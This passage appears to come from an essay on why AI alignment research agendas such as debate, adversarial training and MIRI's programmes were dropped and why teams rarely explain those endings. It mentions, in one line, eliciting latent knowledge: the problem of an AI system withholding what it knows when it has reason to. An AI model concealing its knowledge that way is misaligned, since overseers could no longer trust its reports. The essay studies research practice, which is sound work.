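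Unlike the other agendas, MIRI's 2017 programme was one that outsiders could not continue, because they did not know what it was. OpenAI never announced that it had stopped working on amplification, but people still built on the published idea, so publishing early seems to do more to keep an agenda going than explaining its end.

These cases are biased toward agendas that had famous advocates or later came back, because people remember those agendas and there is enough material to study them. An agenda that three people worked on in 2019 and no one has mentioned since would not make a good case study. So agendas probably end permanently more often than the table suggests.

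#### Explained projects and unexplained agendas

Redwood (adversarial training), OpenAI (debate) and Ought (factored cognition) each explained well why a project ended but said little about the end of the agenda behind it.

A project has a last day and a set of results, but an agenda tends to fade as people find other things more interesting, often without anyone deciding to end it. DeepMind's team did better because it discussed the decision together with the experiment.

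### Why teams stay silent

MIRI's researchers in 2020 and its agent foundations team in 2024 did not write the post-mortems that readers would have liked. The simplest reason is that writing takes time. The researchers were leaving or looking for new projects, and the team's members had to find jobs.

The fullest accounts came from Redwood, DeepMind's team and OpenAI's debate researchers, who all still had salaries and colleagues. When a team breaks up, the people who know the work best have little time to write about it. Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, though, because Coordinal's founder wrote at length while burned out and unfunded. MIRI was already writing a review, and could have explained in one more paragraph why it found the machine learning problems less tractable.

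Teams may also worry about money and reputation. *What just happened?* calls for "honest public conversations" about what went wrong in alignment research. It argues that researchers often hold back because they want to remain part of existing networks of power, money and "ideological security". It also says readers should consider how sincerely people take part in these conversations when deciding whom to work for and whom to fund. Teams that stayed silent would then risk losing staff and funding.

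The cases give mixed support to this explanation. MIRI depended on donations but still wrote that its biggest project had largely failed. Redwood and DeepMind's team mostly received thanks for their candour, and readers of *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* were friendly too. But Redwood's critics could point to its changes of direction, and people leaving OpenAI had a far stronger reason for silence than embarrassment, because they had to sign agreements that put their shares at risk if they criticised the company.

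These examples also come mostly from people who spoke publicly. If a team stays quiet for fear of losing funding, outsiders see only that its papers stop, so we can't tell from these cases how common that fear is. Some well-known groups overcame it, but a student with one grant and no reputation may find that harder.

The row for MIRI's 2017 programme is the least useful in the table because MIRI kept the work secret for safety reasons. Companies may keep research secret for commercial reasons, and outsiders can rarely tell the two motives apart. But secrecy can't explain the case of the machine learning agenda, whose problems were public from the start. DeepMind's team also published in 2025, even though the company had been restricting publications for some years. A negative result about a tool that everyone already has may be easier to get approved than a result that competitors could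 use, though DeepMind has not said whether this made a difference.

Some researchers may say nothing because they don't know why their work failed. Publishing guesses is uncomfortable, so they might prefer to wait until they have the answer, but by then they will probably be working on something else. The cases suggest that waiting is a mistake. Redwood and DeepMind's team both published guesses, which were still useful because readers could see how sure the researchers were and what they based their guesses on.

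### Could an explanation do harm?

The most respectable reason for silence is that a negative verdict might put people off work that would have succeeded. This concern came up on LessWrong in the discussion of an essay presented as a post-mortem of the whole alignment field. The essay describes two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when it has a reason not to. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, produces some toy results and feels that he is making progress. The essay implies that Alice has understood her situation better than Bob has.

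One reader replied that this was massively overconfident about both problems. He agreed that he would drop a research direction if a theoretical argument ruled out every solution, but he thought nobody had such an argument here. He compared the situation to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. There may be no fast method that works for every map, but there can still be one for the maps people use. Similarly, a method for supervising AI might fail in the worst case but work well on the neural networks companies build.

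He gave two examples of work that he thought would not exist if the researchers had believed the pessimists: Akbir Khan and colleagues' experiment on debates between language models, and the 2024 paper on latent adversarial training. He wanted newcomers to read the theoretical objections and then run experiments anyway, partly because a field that stops at the first obstacle never trains people to overcome obstacles. Another reader agreed that Alice may have made a big mistake. He argued that even if the worst case has no solution, a partial solution might cover a large class of AI systems, including neural networks.

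The examples are weaker than they look, because Khan's experiment didn't test the obstacle that had worried OpenAI's researchers, and nobody can say what the authors would have done if they had been more pessimistic. But the distinction between the worst case and the usual case matters for how teams should report failures. If a team reports that debate fails on one kind of question, rather than that debate doesn't work, readers can see that it might still work on other kinds.

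The debate agenda is also the best evidence that a precise negative result need not discourage researchers. Barnes and Christiano wrote that they had no fix, and mathematicians responded by working on the problem. The one clear misunderstanding in these cases followed MIRI's vague 2020 announcement.

Explicit retractions may have put more people off a topic than these cases show, because people who are put off rarely say so. But quiet abandonment can also put people off, if they assume that an agenda without recent papers must have failed.

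DeepMind's team handled the risk sensibly by stating the limits of its result. Alice could do the same in an afternoon by listing the approaches she tried, the assumption that made each one fail, and whether she thinks that assumption holds for real neural networks. The next person to work on latent knowledge could then start with the approaches she didn't try.
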